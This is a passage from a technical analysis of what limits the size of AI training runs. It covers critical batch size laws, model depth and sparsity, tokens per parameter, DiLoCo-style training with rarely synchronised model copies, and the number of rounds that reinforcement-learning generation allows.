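The closed form and the simulator agree better for the law of Zhang and colleagues. The closed form gives 1.6e30 FLOP, about half the value that Epoch AI reports from the simulator. In the closed form, the larger batch at 3e23 FLOP raises the limit by a factor of about five, and faster batch growth after that raises it by another factor of seven or eight. The limit would still rise if present models can already use larger batches than the baseline assumes, even if the exponent is no higher than 1/6.

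For the newer GB300 and Vera Rubin racks, latency set an efficiency limit of 2.6e30 FLOP when batch size and depth grew together. With the law of Zhang and colleagues, this limit also rises, to about 7e32 FLOP.

Keeping the batch fixed at 17 million tokens would lower the latency limit to about 5e30 FLOP but leave the efficiency limit close to its published value. The fixed batch is four times as large as the baseline's starting batch, which compensates for its lack of growth up to roughly the scale of the efficiency limit.

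A developer near the latency limit could also choose a batch above the 20% threshold. For large batches, this threshold is about one fifth of the critical batch size defined by McCandlish and colleagues, and a run there takes six times the minimum number of steps. Increasing the batch fivefold would cut the number of steps to a third but require two thirds more tokens. The developer could then train a model three times as large in the same three months. But even an unlimited batch could reduce the steps only sixfold, and nearly all of the extra computation would go to improving gradients that are already accurate.

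### How far the laws must stretch

All of the experiments were far smaller than the runs in question. The largest compute-optimal run by Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on about 25 billion tokens, which takes 1.8e20 FLOP. A run at the baseline efficiency limit would use 100 million times as much compute. Training the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on 600 billion tokens takes 2.5e22 FLOP, about a millionth of the limit.

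The gap is smaller when measured in data, which is the better comparison if the critical batch depends mainly on data. A run of 1e28 FLOP would use about 7,400 times as many tokens as the largest compute-optimal run of Zhang and colleagues and 300 times as many as the OLMo training budget. Even so, the simulated limit of 3e30 FLOP requires a batch of about 340 million tokens, 20 times the critical batch measured in the OLMo models. The limit of 3e33 FLOP requires nearly 8 billion tokens per batch.

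Experiments on small models also can't determine the exponent very precisely. Between 85 million and 1.2 billion parameters, the measured law predicts that the critical batch grows 3.5-fold, while the theory based on loss predicts 2.4-fold. Zhang and colleagues doubled the batch size from one test to the next, so they had to distinguish these two outcomes by fitting a curve between widely spaced points. An error of 0.05 in the exponent for data would change the predicted batch at 1e28 FLOP by a factor of 1.6 and the efficiency limit by a factor of at least 2.4.

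The batch sizes now in use are consistent with fast growth in the critical batch size but don't confirm it. For 15 trillion tokens, the reported amount for Llama 3 70B, the law gives a critical batch of 28 million tokens, well within the 4 to 60 million that developers commonly use. But a developer may accept a batch above the critical size to finish sooner, so the use of a given batch size is little evidence that it is efficient.

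The levelling-off in the OLMo models is the main reason for doubt. Merrill and colleagues note that growth in the critical batch during training should raise the best single batch size for longer runs. They don't know whether their curve would produce the square-root growth with data that Zhang and colleagues and, in 2025, Bergsma and colleagues found. If the critical batch stops growing after the early part of training, its average over the run will approach a constant as runs get longer, and the limits in the first row of the table will apply.

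On this evidence, an efficiency limit between 2e28 and 3e30 FLOP for H100s is more plausible than one of 3e33. Two groups have found that the largest useful batch size grows roughly with the square root of the amount of data, while the higher figure depends on a law for a different quantity. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also regard 3e33 FLOP as rather optimistic. Epoch AI suspects that leading developers have better measurements that they haven't published.

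### Optimizers and larger batches

The critical batch also depends on the optimizer. Zhang and colleagues tested momentum, a technique that carries part of each correction over into the next. With small batches, training without momentum was almost as fast, but it fell further behind each time they doubled the batch. The schedule-free optimizer worked well with small batches but much worse above about 1,000 sequences. An optimizer that works well in today's runs may therefore be a poor choice for much larger batches.

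Averaging the parameters over recent steps also helped, especially with large batches. The average smooths out noise that would otherwise require lowering the learning rate towards the end of training. Averaging requires extra memory for a second set of parameters, but no extra gradient steps.

Second-order methods might allow a larger increase. They use the curvature of the loss to choose the direction and length of each step, whereas ordinary methods rely mainly on the gradient. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think these methods could greatly increase the critical batch if they became practical for the largest runs. But calculating the full curvature of a large model's loss is normally infeasible, so developers would have to approximate it or update it only occasionally. The curvature can also be close to zero or negative, and then a naive step would be far too long or go in the wrong direction.

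## Experiments on depth, sparsity and data per parameter

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph say that wider, shallower models, like larger batches, could allow much larger training runs. Halving the number of layers would raise both limits fourfold, as would doubling the batch size. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much quality the models would lose.

### The depth of existing models

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph fitted the curve L = 0.088 × N^0.27 to the models of Hoffmann and colleagues, where L is the number of layers and N is the number of parameters. On this curve, a model with ten times the parameters has 1.9 times as many layers and is 2.3 times as wide. The fit is close (R² = 94.7%), and it also holds for models much larger than those it was based on, the largest of which had about 16 billion parameters. The table compares the curve with Falcon and with three models whose layer counts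 come from *The Depth Delusion* (Fahim and Karim, 2026).

| Model | Parameters | Layers according to the curve | Actual layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 75 | 80 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 96 | 96 |
| Falcon-180B | 180 billion | 96 | 80 |
| PaLM (Google) | 540 billion | 130 | 118 |

The agreement shows what developers do, but not that they are right to do it. Hoffmann and colleagues varied size and data while keeping the proportions of their models fairly constant, so their results can't show whether other proportions would have worked better. Most other models vary little in their proportions too. *Gemstones* (McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2025) plotted the width and depth of models from industry and from earlier scaling studies, and most of them lay along a single line. Developers often increase width and depth in fixed proportion, but *Theory of Scaling Laws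 for In-Context Regression* (2025) points out that existing theory can't justify this as the best use of compute. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph concede that their curve may be only a rule of thumb.

### What a shallower model costs

McLeish and colleagues varied width and depth separately across 22 models with 50 million to 2 billion parameters, 3 to 80 layers and widths from 256 to 3,072. They trained each model on 350 billion tokens. For the same number of FLOP, deeper models reached a lower loss and did better on benchmarks. Among three models with about a billion parameters, for example, the one with 18 layers was more accurate than the one with 8, and the one with 36 was more accurate than both.

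Wider models did better when compared by GPU hours, because they trained faster. McLeish and colleagues used tensor parallelism without a pipeline and warn that the result may not hold for other ways of dividing the work. A pipeline would probably reduce the disadvantage of deep models.

*The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) measures the penalty more clearly by reporting the loss of 14 models with about 20 million parameters each and between 1 and 40 layers. Seven of them appear below.

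| Layers | Width | Loss | Difference from the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,276 | 1.291 | 0.235 |
| 2 | 916 | 1.145 | 0.089 |
| 5 | 564 | 1.085 | 0.028 |
| 10 | 424 | 1.064 | 0.007 |
| 20 | 296 | 1.057 | 0.000 |
| 24 | 272 | 1.057 | best |
| 40 | 196 | 1.059 | 0.002 |

The minimum is very flat. Reducing the depth from 24 layers to 10 raises the loss by less than 1%, while reducing it to 2 raises the loss by about 8%. The curve fitted to Hoffmann and colleagues' models gives 8 layers for a model of this size. That is shallower than the best model in the series, but its loss is only about 0.013 higher.

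Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, looked for a general law. They took about 200 data points from the Chinchilla experiments and fitted a formula with separate terms for width m, depth L and data D:

loss = a / m^0.98 + b / L^1.2 + c / D^0.30 + constant.

The average error was 0.4%. The depth exponent has a large uncertainty of ±0.3, partly because width and depth grew together in these models. The number of parameters, N, is roughly proportional to m² × L, so the formula implies that the depth that minimizes the loss for a given N grows as N^0.29, with a range of N^0.25 to N^0.35 from the uncertainty in the depth exponent. In practice, depth grows as N^0.27, which may therefore be close to optimal.

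The 20-million-parameter models support this form of the law. With both exponents set to 1, the formula 1.024 + 5.4 / width + 0.265 / depth reproduces 13 of the 14 losses to within about 0.006. The two-layer model is the exception, with a lower loss than the formula predicts.

If the law also held for very large models, it would be possible to weigh the cost of a shallower design against its benefit. With both exponents at 1, width accounts for two thirds of the size-dependent loss at the best shape, and depth for one third. Reducing the depth to a fraction k of the best value, and widening the model to keep the same number of parameters, multiplies this loss by

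(2 × √k + 1/k) / 3.

At the best shape, the part of the loss that depends on model size is inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of parameters, so a larger model can make up for a worse shape.

| Depth relative to the best | Size-dependent loss | Parameters needed to make up for it | Increase in both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 1.14 times | 1.5 times | 4 times |
| One quarter | 1.7 times | 4.6 times | 16 times |
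| One tenth | 3.5 times | 45 times | 100 times |

Halving the depth raises the limits fourfold, but the run then needs about 1.5 times as much compute to reach the same quality, so the gain in useful compute is about 2.7-fold. The gain is about 3.5-fold at a quarter of the depth, and at lower depths it shrinks. On this estimate, using shallower models could raise the limits by about half an order of magnitude in useful compute, much less than the hundredfold increase in the last row.

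Liu and colleagues also offer an explanation for the law. They found that each middle layer of Pythia-410m, a small open model, changed nearly all tokens by similar small amounts, and that the changes in neighbouring layers were only weakly correlated. They conclude that most layers make similar estimates whose errors partly cancel out, as in an average, which they call an inefficient use of depth that better architectures might improve on. An average doesn't depend on the order of the values in it, so an architecture that ran some of these layers in parallel might shorten the sequential chain, though this is speculative.

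### A claim that present models are too deep

Fahim and Karim reach the more radical conclusion that, beyond a critical depth, extra layers increase the loss. They trained 30 models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In their largest comparison, between two models of roughly 7 billion parameters, the one with 64 layers had a loss of 2.417, compared with 2.298 for the one with 32. By their formula, GPT-3 should have had about 23 layers instead of 96. If they are right, developers could raise both limits about 17-fold and also get better models.

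The evidence for this is weak. Fahim and Karim list a single peak learning rate for all models, whereas McLeish and colleagues used a method meant to keep the learning rate suitable across sizes and shapes. An unsuitable learning rate could explain why the deepest models did badly. Fahim and Karim also trained each model with only one random seed, and they give two different parameter counts for each of the models with 32 and 64 layers.

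The formula also doesn't fit Fahim and Karim's results. It gives a critical depth of 20 layers at the width of their best 7-billion-parameter model, which had 32 layers. They also fitted a power law in which critical depth grows as width^0.44. Scaled up from their critical depth of 15 layers at a width of 512, it gives about 62 layers for GPT-3, which would raise the limits only 2.4-fold.

### Sparse models

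A sparse model has E times as many parameters as each token uses, where E is the sparsity factor. In the closed forms, E doesn't change the total number of parameters N that a developer can train in three months. But each token passes through only N/E of them, so with 20N tokens the run takes 120N²/E FLOP. For a given batch size, both limits therefore fall by a factor of E.

The experts share the batch. An H100 node needs about 591 tokens at a time to work efficiently, but if eight experts divide a micro-batch of that size, each gets only about 74. To give every expert enough tokens, the developer has to use larger micro-batches, so fewer copies of the model can run in parallel.

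A larger batch can compensate, but sparsity raises the limits only if the usable batch grows faster than the square root of E. The table shows the efficiency limit for H100s and a model with E = 8, starting from the dense model's batch of 4 million tokens.

| How batch size grows with sparsity | Batch size | Efficiency limit |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 4 million tokens | 2.4e27 FLOP |
| With the square root of E | 11 million tokens | 1.9e28 FLOP, as for a dense model |
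| In proportion to E | 32 million tokens | 1.5e29 FLOP |

The simulator assumes the second case. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph looked for evidence in 2024, but the most recent scaling law they knew of for sparse models, by Krajewski and colleagues, kept the sparsity factor at 64 and so couldn't show the effect of changing it. Experiments by Zhang and colleagues on dense models suggest a less favourable answer. If the critical batch of sparse models also depends mainly on the amount of data, sparsity doesn't enlarge the batch for a given number of tokens, and the first row of the table applies.

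The closed form also assumes that a sparse model needs 20 tokens for each of its parameters, including those a given token doesn't use. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph list this as an open question. If 20 tokens per active parameter were enough, a model with E = 8 would need an eighth as much data as the closed form assumes. A developer could then train a sparse model with 101 trillion parameters, 12.6 trillion of them active, with the same 1.9e28 FLOP that the largest dense model requires. Sparsity would no longer lower the limit, even with an unchanged batch.

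### More or less data per parameter

For a fixed batch size and depth, the efficiency limit is a cap on the number of tokens, just as the latency limit is. For H100s, the cap is about 252 trillion tokens, compared with 7.3 quadrillion at the latency limit. A dense model with r tokens per parameter has D/r parameters, so the largest run is

C = 6 × D² / r.

With 100 tokens per parameter instead of 20, the largest model that H100s can train efficiently has 252 trillion / 100 = 2.5 trillion parameters. Training it takes 6 × 2.5e12 × 2.52e14 = 3.8e27 FLOP, a fifth of the original limit. The latency limit also falls to a fifth, from 1.6e31 to 3.2e30 FLOP. Llama 3 70B's ratio of over 200 tokens per parameter would reduce both limits to less than a tenth of their original values.

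For a fixed amount of compute, going from 20 to 100 tokens per parameter makes the model 2.2 times smaller and requires 2.2 times as many training steps. Each step must then finish in less than half the time, and the smaller matrices are harder to divide among GPUs.

In practice the limits would fall less, because a smaller model also has fewer layers. If depth grows as N^0.27, the limits at 100 tokens per parameter are about 40% of their values at 20 tokens per parameter, instead of 20%. If the batch size also grows with the amount of data, as Zhang and colleagues found, the limits are about 60% of those values.

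Undertraining has the opposite effect. The next table keeps batch size and depth fixed and compares each choice with the best use of the same compute. The last column assumes that the reducible loss is the sum of two terms, one inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of parameters and the other to the cube root of the number of tokens, and that the terms are equal at 20 tokens per parameter.

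| Tokens per parameter | Efficiency limit | Latency limit | Extra reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.8e27 FLOP | 3.2e30 FLOP | 4% |
| 20 | 1.9e28 FLOP | 1.6e31 FLOP | none |
| 5 | 7.6e28 FLOP | 6.4e31 FLOP | 3% |
| 1 | 3.8e29 FLOP | 3.2e32 FLOP | 13% |

A developer who has reached the cap on tokens can therefore still lower the loss somewhat by making the model larger. Going from 20 to 5 tokens per parameter quadruples the compute and lowers the reducible loss by about 18%, compared with 21% if the data could grow as well. But the part of the loss that depends on data stays the same, so even an infinitely large model could only halve the reducible loss. Greater depth would also reduce the gain. If the number of layers grows as N^0.27, the limits at 5 tokens per parameter rise only 2.2-fold.

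The best ratio of tokens to parameters may change with scale. It stays constant if the best number of parameters grows as compute to the power 0.5. McLeish and colleagues found that this exponent depends heavily on which data points go into the fit. On their own models it ranged from 0.46 to 0.80. The highest value came only from checkpoints beyond 120 billion tokens, where even the largest models had seen at least 60 tokens per parameter. With checkpoints up to 100 billion tokens, the same method gave 0.50.

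The exponent fitted to Hoffmann and colleagues' data is also sensitive to this choice. It rose from 0.51 to 0.61 when the fit used a reduced sample from five of their models instead of all the data. If the best ratio is 20 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's size, an exponent of 0.51 gives a best ratio of about 16 at 1e28 FLOP, while 0.61 gives about 2. By the formula above, that difference alone would change both limits about sevenfold.

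## Experiments with model copies that synchronize rarely

The latency and efficiency limits both assume synchronous training, in which no chip starts the next gradient step until all chips have combined their work. In local-update training, several copies of a model instead take many steps separately and combine their parameters only occasionally. The main example is DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication" training), which Google DeepMind researchers developed for groups of chips with slow links between them.

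### The DiLoCo algorithm

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, describe a cycle with five stages.

1. All copies start from the same parameters, θ.
2. Each copy takes H ordinary gradient steps on its own share of the text, without contacting the others.
3. Each copy m calculates how far it has moved, Δ_m = θ − θ_m, where θ_m stands for its new parameters.
4. The copies average these changes in an all-reduce.
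5. A second optimizer, the outer optimizer, treats the average as if it were a gradient and uses it to update θ. All copies continue from the result.

DiLoCo's outer optimizer uses a form of momentum to apply the average change to θ. In the experiments, this worked better than subtracting the average change directly, which would make the new θ the average of the copies.

DiLoCo would have cut the traffic per GPU over Falcon's whole training run from about 9 petabytes to 18 terabytes if the copies had synchronized every 500 steps (H = 500), as in most of the 2023 experiments. Falcon's 64 copies exchanged gradients at every step, and each GPU needed about 1.8 seconds to receive 11 gigabytes. Over 500 steps, that adds up to 5.5 terabytes and 15 minutes. With DiLoCo, each GPU would have received 11 gigabytes once in those 500 steps, after about half an hour of arithmetic.

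A longer interval saves more traffic but lets the copies drift further apart. When Douillard, Feng and colleagues increased H from 50 to 1,000, the perplexity of a 150-million-parameter model rose by 2.9%. (Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.)

### Partial, overlapped and compressed exchanges

In the original method, the copies exchange all their parameters at once and wait for the exchange to finish, so the links between them are idle most of the time and then overloaded. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) makes three changes to avoid this.

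The copies exchange one fragment of the model at a time, for example three layers, with each fragment on its own schedule. Every fragment still goes H steps between exchanges, so total traffic stays the same, but peak traffic is much lower. The copies also keep training while a fragment is in transit, and mix the shared result into their own parameters a few steps later. They send each number in 4 bits instead of 32.

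In a simulation, ordinary data parallelism needed about 300 gigabits per second between copies of a 100-billion-parameter model to keep the chips computing 95% of the time, while Streaming DiLoCo needed between 1 and 5 gigabits per second. Larger models didn't need more bandwidth, because their steps take longer and leave more time for the exchange. The simulation did not include the links within each copy.

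Fragments also save memory. DiLoCo stores the last shared parameters and the outer optimizer's momentum, which adds about two thirds to the memory for parameters and optimizer state. If the chips hold this extra data for only one fragment at a time and the rest stays in the host computer's memory, the increase is about 2% for a 100-billion-parameter model.

Overlapping is risky because the shared result is already out of date when it arrives. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports a test of overlapping without fragments on 1.5-billion-parameter models. With a delay of five steps, training broke down after about 900 steps in one run and about 500 in another. The test used a reimplementation because the original code isn't public, but it suggests that overlapped training must update only a small part of the model at a time to stay stable.

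Compression works well down to about 4 bits. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on a 2-billion-parameter model, going from 16 bits to 4 raised the loss by only 0.09%, but 2 bits raised it by 32% and 1 bit by 83%. Developers can also send only the largest changes, which is called sparsification. They often store the rest and add it to a later exchange so that small changes aren't lost.

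### Asynchronous training

Even with rare exchanges, the copies in DiLoCo have to wait for the slowest one. Decoupled DiLoCo removes this wait by letting each copy train at its own speed and send fragments to a central program, the synchronizer, which runs on ordinary processors. The synchronizer can update a fragment after receiving it from just one copy, but it waits briefly for others if there is time to spare. Copies that have processed more text count for more in the average.

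The brief wait was important. Decoupled DiLoCo trained a 2-billion-parameter model with eight copies on two types of Google's TPU chips, whose speeds differed by up to 18%, and added random variation in speed. When the synchronizer waited for all eight copies, the cluster did useful work 84% of the time. Without any waiting, the figure rose to 100%, but the average score fell from 54.4 to 51.4 on text benchmarks and from 37.6 to 25.7 on image benchmarks. With the brief wait, the cluster stayed fully busy and the scores were 55.3 on text and 37.0 on images.

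A copy can also fail without stopping the others. To estimate the benefit, the team modelled clusters in which each chip fails once a year on average. The table gives the share of the cluster's time spent on useful steps. The synchronous system in this comparison can continue with fewer chips after a failure, but it has to pause to reorganize first.

| Chips | Synchronous | 8 copies | 16 copies |
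|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 88% | 98% | 99% |
| 300,000 | 80% | 96% | 98% |
| 1.2 million | 58% | 88% | 93% |
| 2.4 million | 40% | 80% | 86% |

The last row is close to the 2.5 million H100s that a run at the efficiency limit would need. At that size, a chip would fail every 13 seconds. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulator leaves out failures, so this is a separate constraint. Under these assumptions, failures alone would reduce a synchronous run to 80% at about 300,000 chips, long before data movement did. But the team chose the failure rate arbitrarily, and its real experiments used only thousands of chips.

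### Losses compared with synchronous training

Charles, Teston and colleagues made the most systematic comparison in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025). They trained models with 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, using H = 30 and one, two, four or eight copies, and searched for the best learning rates and batch size in each case. They fitted scaling laws to the results and used these laws to choose the settings for models with 4 and 10 billion parameters. The table shows the loss for five of the sizes. All models in a row were trained on the same amount of text.

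| Parameters | Synchronous | DiLoCo, 1 copy | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 million | 3.167 | 3.162 | 3.182 | 3.213 | 3.265 |
| 550 million | 2.653 | 2.645 | 2.657 | 2.673 | 2.698 |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | 2.317 | 2.323 | 2.332 | 2.351 |
| 4 billion | 2.224 | 2.219 | 2.220 | 2.230 | |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | 2.086 | 2.086 | 2.096 | |

With a single copy, DiLoCo saves no traffic and differs from ordinary training only in its outer optimizer, but it reached a slightly lower loss at every model size. Adding copies raised the loss, but by less in larger models. With eight copies, the loss was 3.1% higher than in synchronous training at 90 million parameters and 1.1% higher at 2.4 billion. Making up the difference would take about 1.9 times as much compute for the smaller model and 1.25 times as much for the larger one, according to the scaling law for synchronous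 training.

Charles and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo improves relative to synchronous training as models grow. The results for two copies support this, but those for four copies are less clear. With four copies, DiLoCo's disadvantage shrank from 1.5% at 90 million parameters to 0.3% at 2.4 billion, then stayed at 0.3% up to 10 billion, although the separate power laws fitted to the smaller models imply that it should overtake synchronous training at about 4 billion. Charles and colleagues didn't tune the two largest models individually, so better settings might still close the gap.

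The Decoupled DiLoCo experiments used eight model copies and somewhat different measures. The table gives average benchmark scores for synchronous training and for Decoupled DiLoCo without simulated failures.

| Model and training data | Text, synchronous | Text, Decoupled | Images, synchronous | Images, Decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion parameters, 72 billion tokens | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
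| 9 billion parameters, 141 billion tokens | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |
| 5 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 70.1 | 69.8 | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| Sparse, 2.8 billion active parameters, 170 billion tokens | 68.4 | 67.9 | 54.9 | 55.1 |

The text scores are nearly equal. On images, Decoupled DiLoCo was behind in the two shorter runs with dense models and level in the other two. Simulated failures made little difference to the quality of the 5-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens. However, Acker and colleagues reported in 2025 that their version of DiLoCo was worse than synchronous training, as the Decoupled DiLoCo team notes.

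Quality becomes harder to maintain with more copies. In a 2-billion-parameter model, going from eight copies to 16 left the text score unchanged but reduced the image score from 37.6 to 33.6. One reason may be that the copies move in very different directions. Their changes were almost at right angles to each other, except in the part of the model that converts tokens into lists of numbers. The average of M such changes is only about 1/√M as long as each of them, or a quarter as long with 16 copies. Decoupled DiLoCo corrects for this by averaging lengths and directions separately. With plain averaging, the image score for 16 copies was only 28.2.

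There is little evidence on how much quality is lost when training uses hundreds or thousands of copies. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that going from one copy to eight reduces quality as much as a 1.5-fold cut in compute would. Extending the same trend to 10,000 copies gives a sixfold cut, which Epoch AI calls a naive estimate. If the loss continues to shrink as models grow, sixfold is too pessimistic for large models. But the trend could get worse if the copies' changes have less and less in common as the number of copies rises.

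### The largest models trained this way

The largest published examples come from groups that pool computers over the internet. INTELLECT-1, from the company Prime Intellect, has 10 billion parameters and trained on 1 trillion tokens, which takes 6e22 FLOP. Every 100 steps, its copies exchanged their parameter changes as 8-bit numbers. The 100 steps took about 38 minutes, and the exchange took 7 minutes.

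Covenant-72B, with 72 billion parameters, is probably the largest model known to have been trained with local updates. Its training method combines DiLoCo with low-precision numbers and sparsification. Epoch AI described the run in December 2025, while it was still in progress, and Lidin and colleagues published a report on the model in 2026. At 20 tokens per parameter, training a model of this size would take about 6e23 FLOP, roughly a thirty-thousandth of the efficiency limit for H100s.

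Google's largest published experiments are smaller. Decoupled DiLoCo trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight copies spread across several parts of the United States, but only to measure speed.

These runs show that local updates work at tens of billions of parameters, but they provide little evidence of how much local updates reduce model quality. A controlled comparison would require a second, synchronous run with the same data and architecture. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 is about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model trained with similar compute at around the same time. The two models differ in so many other ways that this comparison can only rule out a very large loss in quality.

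### Effect on the efficiency limit

Rare exchanges reduce only the traffic between copies. In the closed-form calculation for H100s, the gradient exchange between 34 copies lengthened each step by 11%. For GB200 racks, it lengthened each step by 26% and reduced utilization to 79%. With an exchange every 100 steps, both increases fall below 1%, even without overlap or compression. A developer near the limit could train about 10% faster on H100s and about 25% faster on GB200 racks.

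Synchronizing copies rarely is useful, but it doesn't change what limits the size of a training run. Utilization falls mainly because the chips within each copy have to split every matrix among themselves, and this tensor parallelism requires an exchange in every layer. DiLoCo, the partial exchanges of Streaming DiLoCo and the asynchronous updates of Decoupled DiLoCo all leave this traffic unchanged.

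The total batch size limits how far developers can avoid the problem by using more copies with fewer chips in each, even though communication between copies now adds almost no time. Each copy needs enough tokens per step to keep its pipeline full, about 118,000 in the H100 example. A total batch of 4 million tokens is therefore enough for only 34 copies, whether they exchange gradients at every step or parameters every 500 steps.

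Halving the data that chips exchange within each layer of a copy could raise the limit up to 16-fold, which compressing the parameter changes sent between copies can't do. Pluralis Research, a company that trains models over the internet, has compressed the data passed between pipeline stages up to 100-fold in a model with 8 billion parameters. But pipeline traffic is already small in the H100 example. The bottleneck there is the data exchanged in tensor parallelism, and compressing that would be a different task.

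### Whether the latency limit moves

DiLoCo doesn't shorten the chain of calculations within a step either, so the minimum of 4.3 milliseconds per step from the worked example still applies to each copy. Leaving out the gradient exchange saves less than 1% of that time. Asynchronous updates remove the wait for slow copies, but the formula doesn't include that wait.

In three months, each copy can therefore take at most about 1.8 billion steps. The total amount of text can increase only if the copies together can usefully process more tokens per step than a synchronous run could in one batch. If they can use twice as many, both limits rise fourfold, but dividing the same batch among separate copies gains nothing.

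The 2023 experiments seem to support the condition. Douillard, Feng and colleagues continued training a partly trained 150-million-parameter model for 64,000 steps. A run with the normal batch of about 0.5 million tokens ended at a perplexity of 16.23. Taking eight times as many steps reduced it to 14.72. With the original number of steps, a synchronous run with eight times the batch reached 15.30, and DiLoCo with eight copies reached 15.02. Eight copies thus achieved about 80% of the gain from eight times as many steps, and the larger batch achieved about 60%.

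The synchronous run may have been at a disadvantage. Douillard, Feng and colleagues searched for the best settings for DiLoCo's outer optimizer but left the inner optimizer unchanged, and a larger batch usually needs a higher learning rate. The law of Zhang and colleagues gives a critical batch of about 4.2 million tokens for that amount of text, almost exactly the size of the larger batch. By that law, the run should have lost only a little of the gain, but it lost 40%.

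The same study also varied the number of copies without changing the number of steps, which is the situation a developer would face at the latency limit.

| Copies | Tokens per step, all copies together | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 million | 16.23 |
| 4 | 2.1 million | 15.18 |
| 8 | 4.2 million | 15.02 |
| 16 | 8.4 million | 14.91 |
| 64 | 34 million | 14.96 |

Going from one copy to four helped a great deal, but going from 16 to 64 didn't help. The model may have been too small to learn more, since 64 copies processed over 2 trillion tokens. Still, these results give no reason to expect that adding copies would keep helping indefinitely.

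Charles and colleagues have better evidence, because they tuned the batch size for every method. The table shows the best total batch size for a 2.4-billion-parameter model, calculated from their scaling laws. They say they measure batches in tokens, but their coefficients give plausible values only if the unit is a sequence of 2,048 tokens, which the table assumes.

| Method | Best total batch | Relative to synchronous training |
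|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 200,000 tokens | 1 |
| DiLoCo, 1 copy | 340,000 tokens | 1.7 |
| DiLoCo, 2 copies | 490,000 tokens | 2.5 |
| DiLoCo, 4 copies | 670,000 tokens | 3.3 |
| DiLoCo, 8 copies | 710,000 tokens | 3.5 |

The outer optimizer alone accounts for half or slightly less of the increase, measured on a logarithmic scale. A developer can use it with a single copy of the model and still exchange gradients at every step. Charles and colleagues found that doubling or quadrupling the batch hurt ordinary synchronous training considerably but had little effect on DiLoCo with one copy. Zhang and colleagues got a similar benefit by averaging the parameters over recent steps, also without separate copies.

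Using eight copies instead of one roughly doubles the best batch. If the largest usable batch also doubles, both limits rise fourfold. Making up for the loss of quality would take 1.25 to 1.5 times as much compute, which reduces the gain to about threefold. Across all their models, Charles and colleagues found that the best batch grew with the number of copies to the power 0.34. For 64 copies, this would mean a batch four times as large as for one copy and limits 17 times as high, but they didn't test more than eight.

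The largest usable batch is larger than the best one. The 2.4-billion-parameter model trained on 48 billion tokens, and for that many tokens the law of Zhang and colleagues gives a critical batch of 1.9 million tokens in synchronous training. That is more than twice the best batch for eight DiLoCo copies, so a synchronous run could also use a batch of 710,000 tokens with only a small loss of efficiency. To show that DiLoCo raises the latency limit, researchers would have to measure its critical batch in the same way, which Charles and colleagues didn't do.

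Synchronous training had a slight advantage in two experiments from 2026. Decoupled DiLoCo trained a 2-billion-parameter model with four copies and added 12 more for half of the steps. In a matching synchronous run, the batch grew by the same factor. The number of steps stayed the same, so both runs processed 2.5 times as much text as they would have without the extra chips. The loss fell by 1.30% with more copies and by 1.41% with larger batches. In the second experiment, the total amount of text was fixed, and the extra chips reduced the number of steps by 37%. The loss rose by 0.23% with more copies and by 0.07% with larger batches.

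In the first experiment, the synchronous model scored only 52.3 on the text benchmarks, compared with 60.8 for DiLoCo, even though its loss had fallen further. In the second experiment, the two methods scored nearly the same. A fault in the first synchronous run or its evaluation seems more likely than a real advantage for DiLoCo, but the experiment would have to be repeated to tell.

Synchronizing rarely might raise the latency limit moderately, but the experiments don't establish that it does. DiLoCo tolerates larger batches than ordinary synchronous training, but much of that tolerance seems to come from its outer optimizer. Experiments that increased the number of copies and the batch size by the same factor gave conflicting results. DiLoCo did better in 2023, possibly because the synchronous run was poorly tuned, but synchronous training reached a slightly lower loss in 2026. All of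 these models had at most 10 billion parameters, and their batches were far smaller than the worked example for the latency limit would eventually require.

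## Reinforcement learning: generation time as a separate limit

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph derived both limits for pretraining, in which a model learns from text that already exists. Developers then usually continue with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model learns from its own answers. A round of RL starts with the model writing several answers to each of a set of problems. A program scores them, for example by checking a final number or running some code. The trainer then makes the tokens of the better answers more likely and those of the worse ones less likely. In GRPO, a widely used method, the correction for each answer is proportional to

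(score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores,

where the group consists of all answers to the same problem. If every answer in a group is right, or every answer is wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem.

### Little traffic, but a long wait

A copy of the model can write answers without exchanging data with other copies, and only needs new parameters from time to time. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes an RL run for a 32-billion-parameter model in which volunteers' computers wrote the answers. Sending 62 gigabytes of parameters to these computers over the internet took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 megabits per second. A single GPU in Falcon's cluster had 85 times that bandwidth. Chips that share one copy of a large model still have to exchange data in every layer, but this traffic stays within the copy.

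The drawback is that the model has to write each answer one token at a time. An answer of 50,000 tokens at 100 tokens per second takes 500 seconds. If each round has to wait for the previous one, a run of duration T has at most

T × (tokens per second) / (tokens per answer)

rounds. Three months, taken as 90 days, allow about 15,500. The latency limit, by comparison, allowed 1.8 billion gradient steps.

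| Tokens per answer | Rounds at 50 tokens per second | At 100 tokens per second | At 460 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 78,000 | 155,000 | 720,000 |
| 50,000 | 7,800 | 15,500 | 72,000 |
| 500,000 | 780 | 1,550 | 7,200 |

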